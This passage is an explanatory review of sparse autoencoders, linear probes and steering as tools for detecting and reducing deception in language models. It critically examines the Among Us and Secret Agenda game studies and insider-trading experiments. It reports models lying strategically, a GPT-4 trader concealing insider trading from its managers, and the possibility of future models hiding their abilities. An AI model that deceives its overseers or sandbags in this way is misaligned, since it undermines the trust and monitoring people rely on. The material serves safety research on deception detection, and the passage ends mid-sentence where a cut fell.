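# Sparse autoencoder features and linear probes for detecting and steering deception in language models

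## What are sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering?

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are methods for reading information from the internal state of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In steering, a researcher changes that internal state while the model runs and observes the effect on the text it generates. All three are part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

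Safety researchers hope to use these methods to detect and prevent deception. A well-made lie reads like a true statement, so the text alone is a poor guide to whether a model is deceiving someone. If the model's internal state differs when it lies, a detector could catch the lie, and changing the same part of the state might prevent it. Either approach can work without the other. In a 2025 experiment with models playing Among Us, a party game about hidden impostors, two sparse-autoencoder features detected deception well, but changing them did not make the model lie less.

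*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components and then try to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they name a concept and then look for something in the network that corresponds to it. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for the first approach and probes for the second.

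### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Inside the model, each token has a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, which changes from layer to layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, written h below.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer reads a running vector, called the *residual stream*, computes an update and adds it back to the stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it an obvious place to look for information and to intervene. It is also sensitive, because an error in the stream itself reaches everything downstream, whereas a large error in one sublayer's output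 is only a small error in the whole stream.

Information in these models flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Likewise, a deception detector at any token can use only the text up to that point, which is one reason many probes read the last token of a passage.

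The individual numbers inside a network seldom have one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study of sparse autoencoders from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the usual forms of steering all rely on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, which Jørgensen and Hansen note is somewhat contested.

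### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row for each feature, and there are far more features than entries in h. The encoder computes each feature's value by multiplying the entries of h by the weights in that feature's row, summing the products and adding a constant from b. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. In a well-trained SAE, nearly all entries of f are zero for any given token.

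The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

Here M is the number of features, d₁ is the direction that belongs to feature 1 (a column of the decoder matrix), and c is a constant vector. The rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of directions, and the weights are the feature strengths. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

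The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Raising λ leaves fewer features active on each token, which makes them easier to interpret, but it also makes the reconstruction less accurate. With this formula alone, training could bring the penalty near zero without changing ĥ, by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction d at length 1.

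Later designs changed the sparsity term. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on its open Gemma 2 models with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their summed strength. These SAEs also use a variant of ReLU called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Another design, TopK, keeps the K largest strengths and discards the rest. Both designs separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

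The SAE is trained only on activations, without labels showing which texts contain lies. It learns whatever features help it reconstruct those activations with only a few features active at a time.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If some of a model's information about its own deception is in the remaining variance, which may be up to 35%, no SAE feature will show it. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were also dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Training SAEs can also take a lot of computing power.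 Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for the main Gemma Scope release, using over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

### How features get their labels

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of features, without descriptions of what they respond to. Someone had to discover, for example, that feature 31,164,353 of the largest Claude SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. With millions of features, people can't do this by reading texts one by one, so researchers usually rely on *auto-labels*. Software collects the passages on which a feature is strongest, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, hosts such labels for Gemma Scope and other dictionaries.

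Researchers can check a feature's label by having a language model rate how well the label fits other passages that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Opus on about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The passages with the strongest activations matched the descriptions very well. Passages that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature more weakly included some about other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. But the researchers had chosen these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, and a bridge is easier to recognise than an intention to mislead.

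Labels for abstract concepts deserve more suspicion. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for detection and steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that Neuronpedia's labels often focus on individual words and miss high-level abstractions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the eight features that best separated sentences with the phrase "living room" from sentences without it. One label described mentions of living rooms, but another described objects and materials in scientific experiments.

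Auto-labels also have a limit that better labelling of this kind would not remove, because they describe only the texts that activate a feature. A feature that responds to the topic of lying in crime novels could get the label "deception" as easily as one that is active while the model itself lies. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore proposed matching features to the tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They tested each match by steering with the feature and checking whether the tagged topic appeared in the generated text.

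### Linear probes

A linear probe is much simpler than an SAE. It consists of one vector w and one number b, and it gives every activation a score:

score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. To build a deception probe, a researcher runs the model on honest and dishonest statements, stores the activations, and fits w and b to the labels so that dishonest statements score high and honest ones low. The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

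Fitting a probe takes little data. AxBench has 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. A simpler method, *difference in means*, requires no fitting and sets w to the average activation over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. On AxBench, there was no statistically significant difference in how well the two methods detected concepts.

A statement has many tokens, each with its own activation, so researchers must choose which tokens to probe and how to combine the scores. Kantamneni and colleagues probe the last token. Others score every token and take the mean or the highest score. Two papers that report "a linear probe at layer 20" may therefore describe quite different methods.

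### AUROC, with an example

Probes and SAE features both produce scores. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the standard measure of how well these scores separate positive from negative examples. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

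Suppose a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest statement. The lies at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three honest statements, which makes six wins. The lie at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to 0.6. That is eight wins out of nine, so the AUROC is about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

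Using the detector also requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, it catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one in three honest statements, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.65, it catches the same two lies with no false alarms. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but risky for predicting how well a detector will work in practice. If every score were 0.5 lower on a new kind of text, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a detector with its threshold still at 0.5 would flag nothing.

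### A single SAE feature is also a linear detector

Take one row of the SAE encoder, call it wᵢ, with its constant bᵢ. The strength of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ). For any threshold t of zero or more, the rule "flag the text when feature i is stronger than t" is the same rule as "flag the text when wᵢ·h + bᵢ is greater than t". That is a linear probe with a cut-off. Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". (TopK SAEs are an exception, since there a feature's strength also depends on whether others outrank it, and one row is not enough to compute it.)

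The two methods share a form but differ in where the direction comes from. The probe's w is the direction that best separates a particular set of lies from a particular set of honest statements, so it also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets, such as length, topic or the wording of the prompt. The SAE's wᵢ is learned without those labels, so it cannot overfit to them. But nothing in the SAE's training pushes wᵢ towards deception either, so a suitable row may not exist.

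Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, but choosing a feature from the dictionary usually involves them. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the auto-labels of Gemma Scope features, generated test passages for each concept, and measured how well the feature with that label detected it. The mean AUROC was 0.695. It rose to 0.917 when they used labelled training examples to choose the feature, compared with 0.940 for a linear probe. Most of the gap between the features and the probe therefore came from choosing features by their auto-labels.

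A probe can use several features together. The *SAE probes* of Kantamneni and colleagues use the encoder to convert each activation into feature strengths, keep the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differs most between the two classes, and run logistic regression on those strengths. The result is no longer a linear function of h, because the encoder applies a separate threshold to each feature.

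### Steering and ablation

To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction d and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is generating text:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from what d represents. The direction can be a probe's w, a difference in means, or the decoder direction of an SAE feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses decoder directions scaled to length 1 and adds them at every token, including the user's prompt, the formatting tokens around it and each generated token. In the Qwen model the paper tested, activations had an average length of 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on generated ones, so steering at α = −1,000 adds a vector longer than the average activation on generated tokens.

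*Ablation* removes what a feature contributes:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Bricken and colleagues used ablation to see which predictions get worse when a feature is missing. To ablate a group of features, one subtracts the sum of their contributions, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did in *Decodability is Not Causality* with the features behind a truth probe. Ablation is gentler than negative steering in that it changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive (fᵢ = 0), whereas negative steering adds a fixed −αd at every token.

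A third operation, *clamping*, sets a feature to a chosen value α whatever its natural strength. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the SAE first computes its reconstruction ĥ and the leftover error h − ĥ. The researcher then replaces fᵢ with α, decodes, and adds the leftover error back. Changing one strength from fᵢ to α moves the decoder's output by (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, and adding the error back restores everything else, so the whole procedure comes down to

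h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping is thus steering with a strength that varies from token to token, and clamping to zero is ablation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replaces the activation with the decoder's output, so the edit also removes the error term, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this by adding the decoder direction directly to the activation.

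### The encoder row and the decoder column

Each SAE feature has two vectors, an encoder row wᵢ and a decoder column dᵢ. Detection uses the encoder row to measure how strongly the feature is present. Steering and ablation use the decoder column, which is the direction the feature adds to the activation. The two vectors often start out identical (Lieberum and colleagues, for example, initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder) but diverge during training. In a replication of Bricken and colleagues' work on another small model, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

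A made-up case with two-number activations shows why a feature's encoder row should differ from its direction. Let feature A have the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 is then (2.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with A's direction gives 2.6, which is too high because the two directions overlap and B adds 0.6. The encoder row (1, −0.75) subtracts B's contribution and gives the correct strength, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. But that row would be bad for steering. Adding A's direction to the activation raises A to 3 and leaves B unchanged, while adding the encoder row raises A to about 3.6 and cuts B from 1 to about 0.06.

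A linear probe has only one vector, w, so researchers who steer with a probe use the same vector they use for detection. On AxBench, the fitted probe had one of the best AUROCs for detection but one of the worst steering scores, 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference in means detected concepts equally well and scored 0.239 for steering. Arad and colleagues found on Gemma 2 that the texts that activate an SAE feature can also be poor predictors of how the feature affects the output.

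### Lying, deception, error and role-play

A *lie* is a statement that a model makes even though it internally represents the statement as false. *Deception* is broader and includes any statement or action meant to mislead, even a true statement. Suppose a model playing a game has just sabotaged a machine. If it says "I was never in that room", it is lying. If it truthfully says "I was in the kitchen at noon" to suggest an alibi, it is deceiving without lying.

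A *factual error* is different from both. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia because it learned the wrong answer in training has made a mistake, and its activations need not show any sign of dishonesty. A model that had the right answer available could produce the same words, so a false statement can't be labelled a lie from its text alone. A partial remedy is to ask the same model the same question under a neutral prompt. If it reliably answers Canberra, the Sydney answer was probably not a mistake.

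In *role-play*, a model writes false things that nobody is supposed to take as its own claims, such as a swindler's lines in a short story. Much of the research uses hard cases that fall between role-play and lying. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to judge them incorrectly. A wrong answer there can fit the definition of a lie, since the model may well represent the correct one. But it is weak evidence about deception, because the person who asked for wrong answers is not misled by them.

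Intent is even harder to establish than falsehood. Researchers usually build it into the scenario by giving the model a goal that is easier to reach if someone else believes something false. A model can also process deception without engaging in it. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things.

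### What would count as success

A probe or feature counts as a deception detector only if it scores a model's deceptive statements higher than its honest ones on data that wasn't used to build it, preferably from a different kind of scenario. It also needs a threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate and still works on new text. Its score should stay low on text that only resembles deception, such as honest mistakes, fiction, and truthful text about fraud or betrayal. If every lie in the test comes with an instruction to lie and no honest answer does, a detector that only detects the instruction will appear to detect lies perfectly.

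Detection methods are also worth comparing with a classifier that uses only the text. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues included a classifier that only counts words. Its average AUROC was 0.914, close to that of the best methods that use the model's activations. AxBench tests the detection of topics in passages written by a language model, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for lies. But a high AUROC alone does not prove that a method has found information in the activations that was not already in the words.

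Steering against deception succeeds if the model lies or misleads less often while its output stays coherent and its other abilities stay intact. Without the last two conditions, making the model produce gibberish would count as success. Arad and colleagues therefore include the quality and coherence of the text in their definition of successful steering. In AxBench, a language model similarly gives each steered answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the target concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method whose strength they varied, so a steering result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's other abilities declined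 at that strength. Random directions of the same length are a useful control, because any large enough steering vector will change what a model writes. *Steering grids* tested 50 random directions at its main setting.

An intervention can fail the first condition even when the output stays coherent and changes in the expected place. Tiwari and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly on 800 statements and ablated 16 features to which both their truth probe and the model's True/False decision were sensitive. Every response was still a valid "True" or "False". The ablation switched 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, so these features clearly affected the output, but the share of correct answers did not rise above the 40% measured before the intervention.

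## Where does the claim "detects but cannot steer" come from?

The claim comes from one paper, *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a text version of the party game and searched their activations for signs of deception. They write in the abstract that two SAE features were good at detecting deception but "unable to steer the model to lie less". The paper supports the detection result with a table of AUROCs, but it supports the steering result only with some trials by hand and one printed sample of the model's output.

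### The game and its prompts

Seven language models play on a spaceship map, five as crewmates and two as impostors. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, or by surviving to the limit of 50 time steps. Play alternates between task phases, when players move between rooms, and meetings, which begin when someone reports a body or presses the emergency button. Each meeting has three rounds of discussion and then a vote.

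On each turn, a model receives what its player has seen and a list of available actions. It writes a summary of events so far, a private plan, and one action, which can be a line of speech.

In their conference slides, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say it is surprisingly hard to get models to deceive in an experiment. They argue that most other evaluations either use text the model did not write, or force the model into a situation or persona and make it lie under pressure. The game's rules give an impostor a reason to deceive, and it can do so in many ways over a long game.

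The impostor's prompt contains no instruction to lie, no examples and no personality, but it is still far from neutral. It states the player's role in its second sentence, sets the goal of eliminating the crewmates, mentions that impostors can perform fake tasks, advises the player to speak carefully in meetings because everyone will vote, and lists both impostors. Among Us is also well known, so models were probably trained on text saying that impostors lie.

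Much of the deception involves no obvious falsehood. In one sample, Llama-3.3-70B, playing an impostor, has killed a crewmate and plans to call an emergency meeting to draw attention elsewhere. In another, it points out in a meeting that one player went to Weapons and then seemed to disappear, and it wonders aloud why someone else moved to Navigation. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), impostors in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a different text version of the game, also relied on equivocation more than on outright lies.

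To rank models as impostors, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use an Elo rating, as in chess. If I is an impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

After the game, the model's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the model's expected probability of winning. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 should win 64% of the time, and it gains about 12 points for a win. Across 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But the rating counts wins, and an impostor can also win by killing efficiently or running out the clock, so the rating does not measure how often a model lies.

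### How GPT-4o-mini scored lying and deception

To get labeled data, the researchers ran 400 games between Llama-3.3-70B and Microsoft's Phi-4, 100 for each way of assigning the two models to the two sides. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated each step from 1 to 10 for awareness, lying, deception and planning, based on the state of the game and the player's role, memory, private thoughts and action. The scoring cost $2 in total.

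The lying score depends only on factual correctness. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as saying something factually incorrect, explicitly including hallucination, and do not check whether the model represented the statement as false. A player that makes a false statement by mistake should therefore get a high score, and an impostor that truthfully describes what it was doing should get a low one.

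The deception score covers any attempt to mislead or manipulate other players. A scorer that knows it is reading an impostor's thoughts can easily find such an attempt in them, even when the player is not talking to anyone. In the full sample step that the paper prints, an impostor alone in a room vents to another room and plans to use its assigned task there as an alibi.

Few scores fell between 3 and 7. After reading samples, the researchers judged the scores poorly calibrated but good enough to give the right yes-or-no labels. Crewmates almost never lied, while impostors sometimes told the truth, perhaps to gain trust. The lying label therefore varies among an impostor's steps, but the deception label nearly matches the player's role. The researchers acknowledge this correlation and add that the sandbox plausibly needs better ground truth, since more advanced models might learn to deceive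 as crewmates too, to catch impostors.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the same game code to generate some of the training data for its lie detectors, but labelled transcripts by whether the model knowingly stated something false rather than by its role in the game. Under that rule, an impostor's misleading but true alibi is not a positive example.

### The probes on Phi-4

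The linear probes read Phi-4's residual stream at layer 20 of 40. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained them by logistic regression on the activations of the last 10 tokens of each example, with 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA has factual questions, each with correct and incorrect answers.
- DishonestQA has the same questions and answers, with a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest.
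- RepEng is a set of contrasting examples from earlier work on representation engineering by Zou and colleagues.
- The Among Us set has steps from the games, labelled by whether the player was an impostor or a crewmate.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested the probes on the game against GPT-4o-mini's labels. The RepEng probe was not trained on the game, but it reached an AUROC of 0.941 for lying and 0.996 for deception. The probe trained on the game reached 0.863 for lying and 1.000 for deception. They also report in the abstract that probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest stayed above 0.95 even when given only the deceptive statement, without the model's written reasoning.

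These are excellent scores, but a detector could score nearly as high by recognising only the player's role. Suppose five crewmates never lie, two impostors lie on half their turns, and each player takes two turns. That gives two lies and twelve honest steps, ten by crewmates and two by impostors. A detector that gives every impostor step a 1 and every crewmate step a 0 ranks each lie above the ten crewmate steps and ties it with the two honest impostor steps. Ties count as half, so its AUROC for lying is (10 + 1)/12, or about 0.92, although it cannot distinguish an impostor's lies from its honest steps. One probe's score for lying is above that figure and the other's is below it.

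Reading activations only at the spoken statement does not remove this problem, because those activations can still carry information from the sentence that assigns the role. The probes also made some superficial mistakes. In token-by-token scores, they responded to harmless uses of negative words such as "suspicion".

The probes did not transfer to TruthfulQA, even though DishonestQA contains the same questions and answers. DishonestQA also includes an instruction to pretend in the context, which gave the probes something to detect, whereas the TruthfulQA examples differed only in whether the answer was correct.

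Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is because a model reading a wrong answer in TruthfulQA is not trying to be dishonest. To check, they had Phi-4 continue the beginnings of incorrect answers for 30 tokens. Some of the printed continuations support their explanation. Given the start of the claim that crossed eyes get stuck, the model wrote that they get tired and sore. But in another continuation it still wrote that Henry VIII is holding a turkey leg in his portrait. The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the probes detect something other than falsehood. That could be an intention to deceive, as the researchers suggest, or just a context that calls for pretence, and a game with hidden roles provides both.

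They also trained probes on progressively smaller subsets of the same data. Performance on the training and test sets stayed about the same, but the probes pointed in increasingly different directions. Evidently, many directions can separate the two classes, so a probe with a high AUROC may not have found the one the model uses to generate its output.

### The SAE features on Llama-3.3-70B

For the SAE test, the researchers switched to Llama-3.3-70B and used an existing SAE through the API of Goodfire, an interpretability company. They found the features that differed most between the honest and dishonest examples in DishonestQA, kept the top five on each side, and tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates in the game. The table gives the features' auto-labels, most of them shortened or paraphrased.

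| Side in DishonestQA | Auto-label | AUROC, impostor against crewmate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Assistant should promote honesty | 0.967 |
| Dishonest | Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Dishonest | Talk about manipulation, fraud or deceit | 0.675 |
| Dishonest | Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| Dishonest | Assistant explains that it cannot deceive or think like a human | 0.526 |
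| Honest | Assistant is about to give facts or teach something | 0.500 |
| Honest | Assistant is open about its limits and doubts | 0.500 |
| Honest | Assistant should stay humble about philosophical questions | 0.500 |
| Honest | Assistant should encourage honesty when a user wants help deceiving someone | 0.500 |
| Dishonest | Contexts with deception, lying or doubts about truthfulness | 0.182 |

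The two features in the abstract scored 0.967 and 0.851. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose the ten candidates without looking at the game, so the game is a real test on a different kind of data. They singled out the best two after seeing the results, but luck alone is a poor explanation for 0.967, because the best of ten useless features would typically score around 0.56 even with only 100 independent steps from each role. Selecting the best two afterward matters more in practice, because someone with only DishonestQA and the auto-labels would not have known which of the ten to trust.

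The last row shows how badly such a choice could go. An AUROC of 0.182 means that a random crewmate step outscores a random impostor step about 82% of the time, so the feature would mostly flag crewmates if used with the sign its label suggests. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 0.818 and make the feature the third-best detector in the table. The researchers tentatively suggest that it responds when someone analyses deception rather than engages in it, which fits the game because crewmates spend their meetings trying to work out who is lying.

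The four features that scored exactly 0.500 may never have become active in the game, which would make every comparison a tie and explain the score.

All ten scores measure how well a method detects a player's role. The SAE test did not use GPT-4o-mini's lying labels, so a feature scores as well for activating strongly on an impostor's truthful statements as on its lies. Searching the prompt for the words "You are an Impostor" would give a perfect AUROC of 1. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso write that the methods might work for "uninteresting reasons", such as detecting the tokens for the two roles, and suggest renaming the objects in the game. Neutral names would stop a detector from relying on the word "impostor", but an impostor's orders to kill the others would still make its prompt very different from that of a player told to repair the wiring. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's slides list games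 without this label information as future work.

### The steering test

The researchers also used Goodfire's interface to try to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest when it played as an impostor. They describe trying several features and strengths by hand. The impostors kept playing normally under weak steering and began to hallucinate when the steering was stronger.

The printed example uses the top feature, which is about promoting honesty. The model introduces itself as "an honest and honest response", drops words in the middle of sentences, and plans to be transparent about its character and gain the other players' trust. Instead of choosing an action from the list, it writes "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". It also hopes to find out who the other impostor is, although the standard impostor prompt includes that information.

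So the feature did affect the output, and it added text that was recognisably about honesty. But the researchers did not find a strength at which the model stayed coherent and also lied less. The printed example is too incoherent to count as successful steering. It is less clear how well the weaker settings worked.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do not report lie rates with and without steering. "Continued acting normally" is a judgement from reading transcripts, and an impostor that lies on 40% of its turns looks much like one that lies on 50%. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes nearly 400 scored steps with steering and as many without, and more if steps from the same game resemble one another. The GPT-4o-mini scorer was available and cheap, but the paper does not include scores for steered games, the steering strengths they tried, or a comparison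 with random directions of the same length. Steering at moderate strength could therefore still have a modest effect on lying, or the features could have no specific effect on it at any strength.

It is also unclear which direction of steering should reduce lying, because the AUROC table does not show whether the honesty features were scored for being stronger in crewmates or in impostors. If the top feature was stronger in crewmates, the natural test is to turn it up in an impostor. If it was stronger in impostors, it may respond to a conflict with honesty, and turning it up would be an unlikely way to reduce lying.

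### Does the conclusion follow?

The detection and steering tests had different targets, although the phrase "detects but cannot steer" suggests they had the same one. The detection test measured which role a player had, and the steering test measured whether the player lied. A feature could separate the roles almost perfectly and still be equally strong on an impostor's lies and its truthful remarks. There would then be little reason to expect that changing the feature would reduce lying, and its failure to do so would need no deeper causal explanation.

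To test whether a feature detects lying or just the impostor role, one could leave out the crewmates and measure how well the feature separates an impostor's lies from its honest statements. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the feature had detected only the role, while a high AUROC would make the failed steering much more interesting. The Secret Agenda study, which uses another hidden-role game, gives more direct evidence on whether features labeled "deception" activate during particular lies.

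The results also don't show whether probes or SAE features detect deception better, since the RepEng probe scored 0.996 on Phi-4 with deception labels from GPT-4o-mini, while the best SAE feature scored 0.967 on Llama-3.3-70B with labels based on the players' roles. The steering trials used only SAE features, so they don't show whether a probe's direction would have worked better.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso caution that deception in the sandbox may work differently from deception in the real world, and that future models might hide their abilities by pretending not to play deceptively. They also anticipate the objection that winning Among Us requires deception, and answer that the game is a good proxy for agents discovering that deception helps them reach their goals. This is a reasonable defence of the game as a way to produce deception, but the need to deceive complicates the steering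 test, because an impostor that became honest would probably lose. The steering had to work against the goal in the prompt on every turn, and a feature too weak to overcome that goal might still affect a model with less reason to lie.

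## Do features labelled "deception" activate when a model lies?

The Among Us study tested whether features separate impostors from crewmates, which leaves open whether they are active during particular lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with a game in which a model has to answer one question about itself. They checked features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", and most stayed inactive while the model lied. Other work on auto-labels makes this finding plausible, but the study is small and informal, and the researchers call its results preliminary.

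### A game that leads up to one lie

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden political roles. Three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist, and the model is the Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if elected president. The researchers scripted the first five rounds and most of the sixth. The model takes over when it is a candidate for president and two other players have just demanded to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist.

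This gives a cleaner label than GPT-4o-mini's scores in the Among Us study. The model's role is in its prompt, so a false "I am a Liberal" is a lie rather than a mistake, provided the model understood its role (some of the smallest models did not). But the prompt strongly encourages lying. It opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and states that nobody enforces the assembly's law against lying and that the system cannot detect lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot make claims about spontaneous deception.

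All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six that played a version about snails and slugs. Even a model that lies only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, the results have no confidence intervals, and some records were lost when a hosting service closed. Still, the leading models lied in every trial, so the game produces the lies needed to test features.

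### The Gemma Scope features

For the detection test, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They checked whether the matching features were active in transcripts that contained lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of these transcripts. Only feature 5665, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

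The paper reports the result no more precisely than "most" and "reliably". It does not give activation strengths or compare the lies with honest answers to the same question, so the secrecy feature is hard to interpret. The feature could be activating because of the prompt, which describes secret loyalties and hidden roles in a game called Secret Agenda and would be the same if the model told the truth.

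The inactive features are puzzling because the prompt itself mentions deception. It calls the game one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and quotes a law against deception in speeches, so a feature for the topic of deception should respond to those words. If the features were inactive even there, their labels are wrong about the topic. If they were active there but inactive during the model's speech, they track the topic of deception rather than the act. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not say which happened.

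They also checked some transcripts from earlier work, in which GPT-4 plays a stock trader and hides from its managers that it used inside information. Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so an inactive feature is weak evidence about what happens inside Gemma when Gemma itself lies.

### Turning the features up and down

The steering test used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire's dashboard. The Among Us study also used Goodfire's tools. DeLeeuw and colleagues picked more than 100 features by hand, including some labelled as being about deception, lying, scheming and identity. They adjusted these features on a scale from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum.

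The model, playing the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. With the feature labelled "deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. For comparison, the researchers turned down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

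The banana test shows that the dashboard worked and that at least one label was accurate enough to be useful. But it is a weak control for lying, because keeping a model off a topic is easier than changing a decision that the whole prompt pushes it towards. There is also no measurement of whether the Llama features were active during the lies. Suppressing a feature that is already at zero has no effect, so the lie would continue even if the SAE had a good deception feature under another label.

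An appendix lists three exceptions to the general failure. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not. With over 100 features and no reported number of repeats, some of these results could be luck. If the effects are real, the label was a poor guide to which features mattered, since "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" has no obvious connection to honesty.

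### Do the insider-trading features track deception?

DeLeeuw and colleagues got more encouraging results when they ignored the labels. They built 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information and sorted the responses of a compressed 70B Llama model into three groups: the model made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did anything else, which they counted as a refusal. They ranked SAE features by how much their average strength differed between trades and refusals. In two-dimensional plots of the feature strengths, the trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters.

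Making an illegal trade is not the same as deceiving someone. In the original experiment with GPT-4, the deception came afterwards, when the model reported to its managers. The labels of the top features also point to the subject and format of the text:

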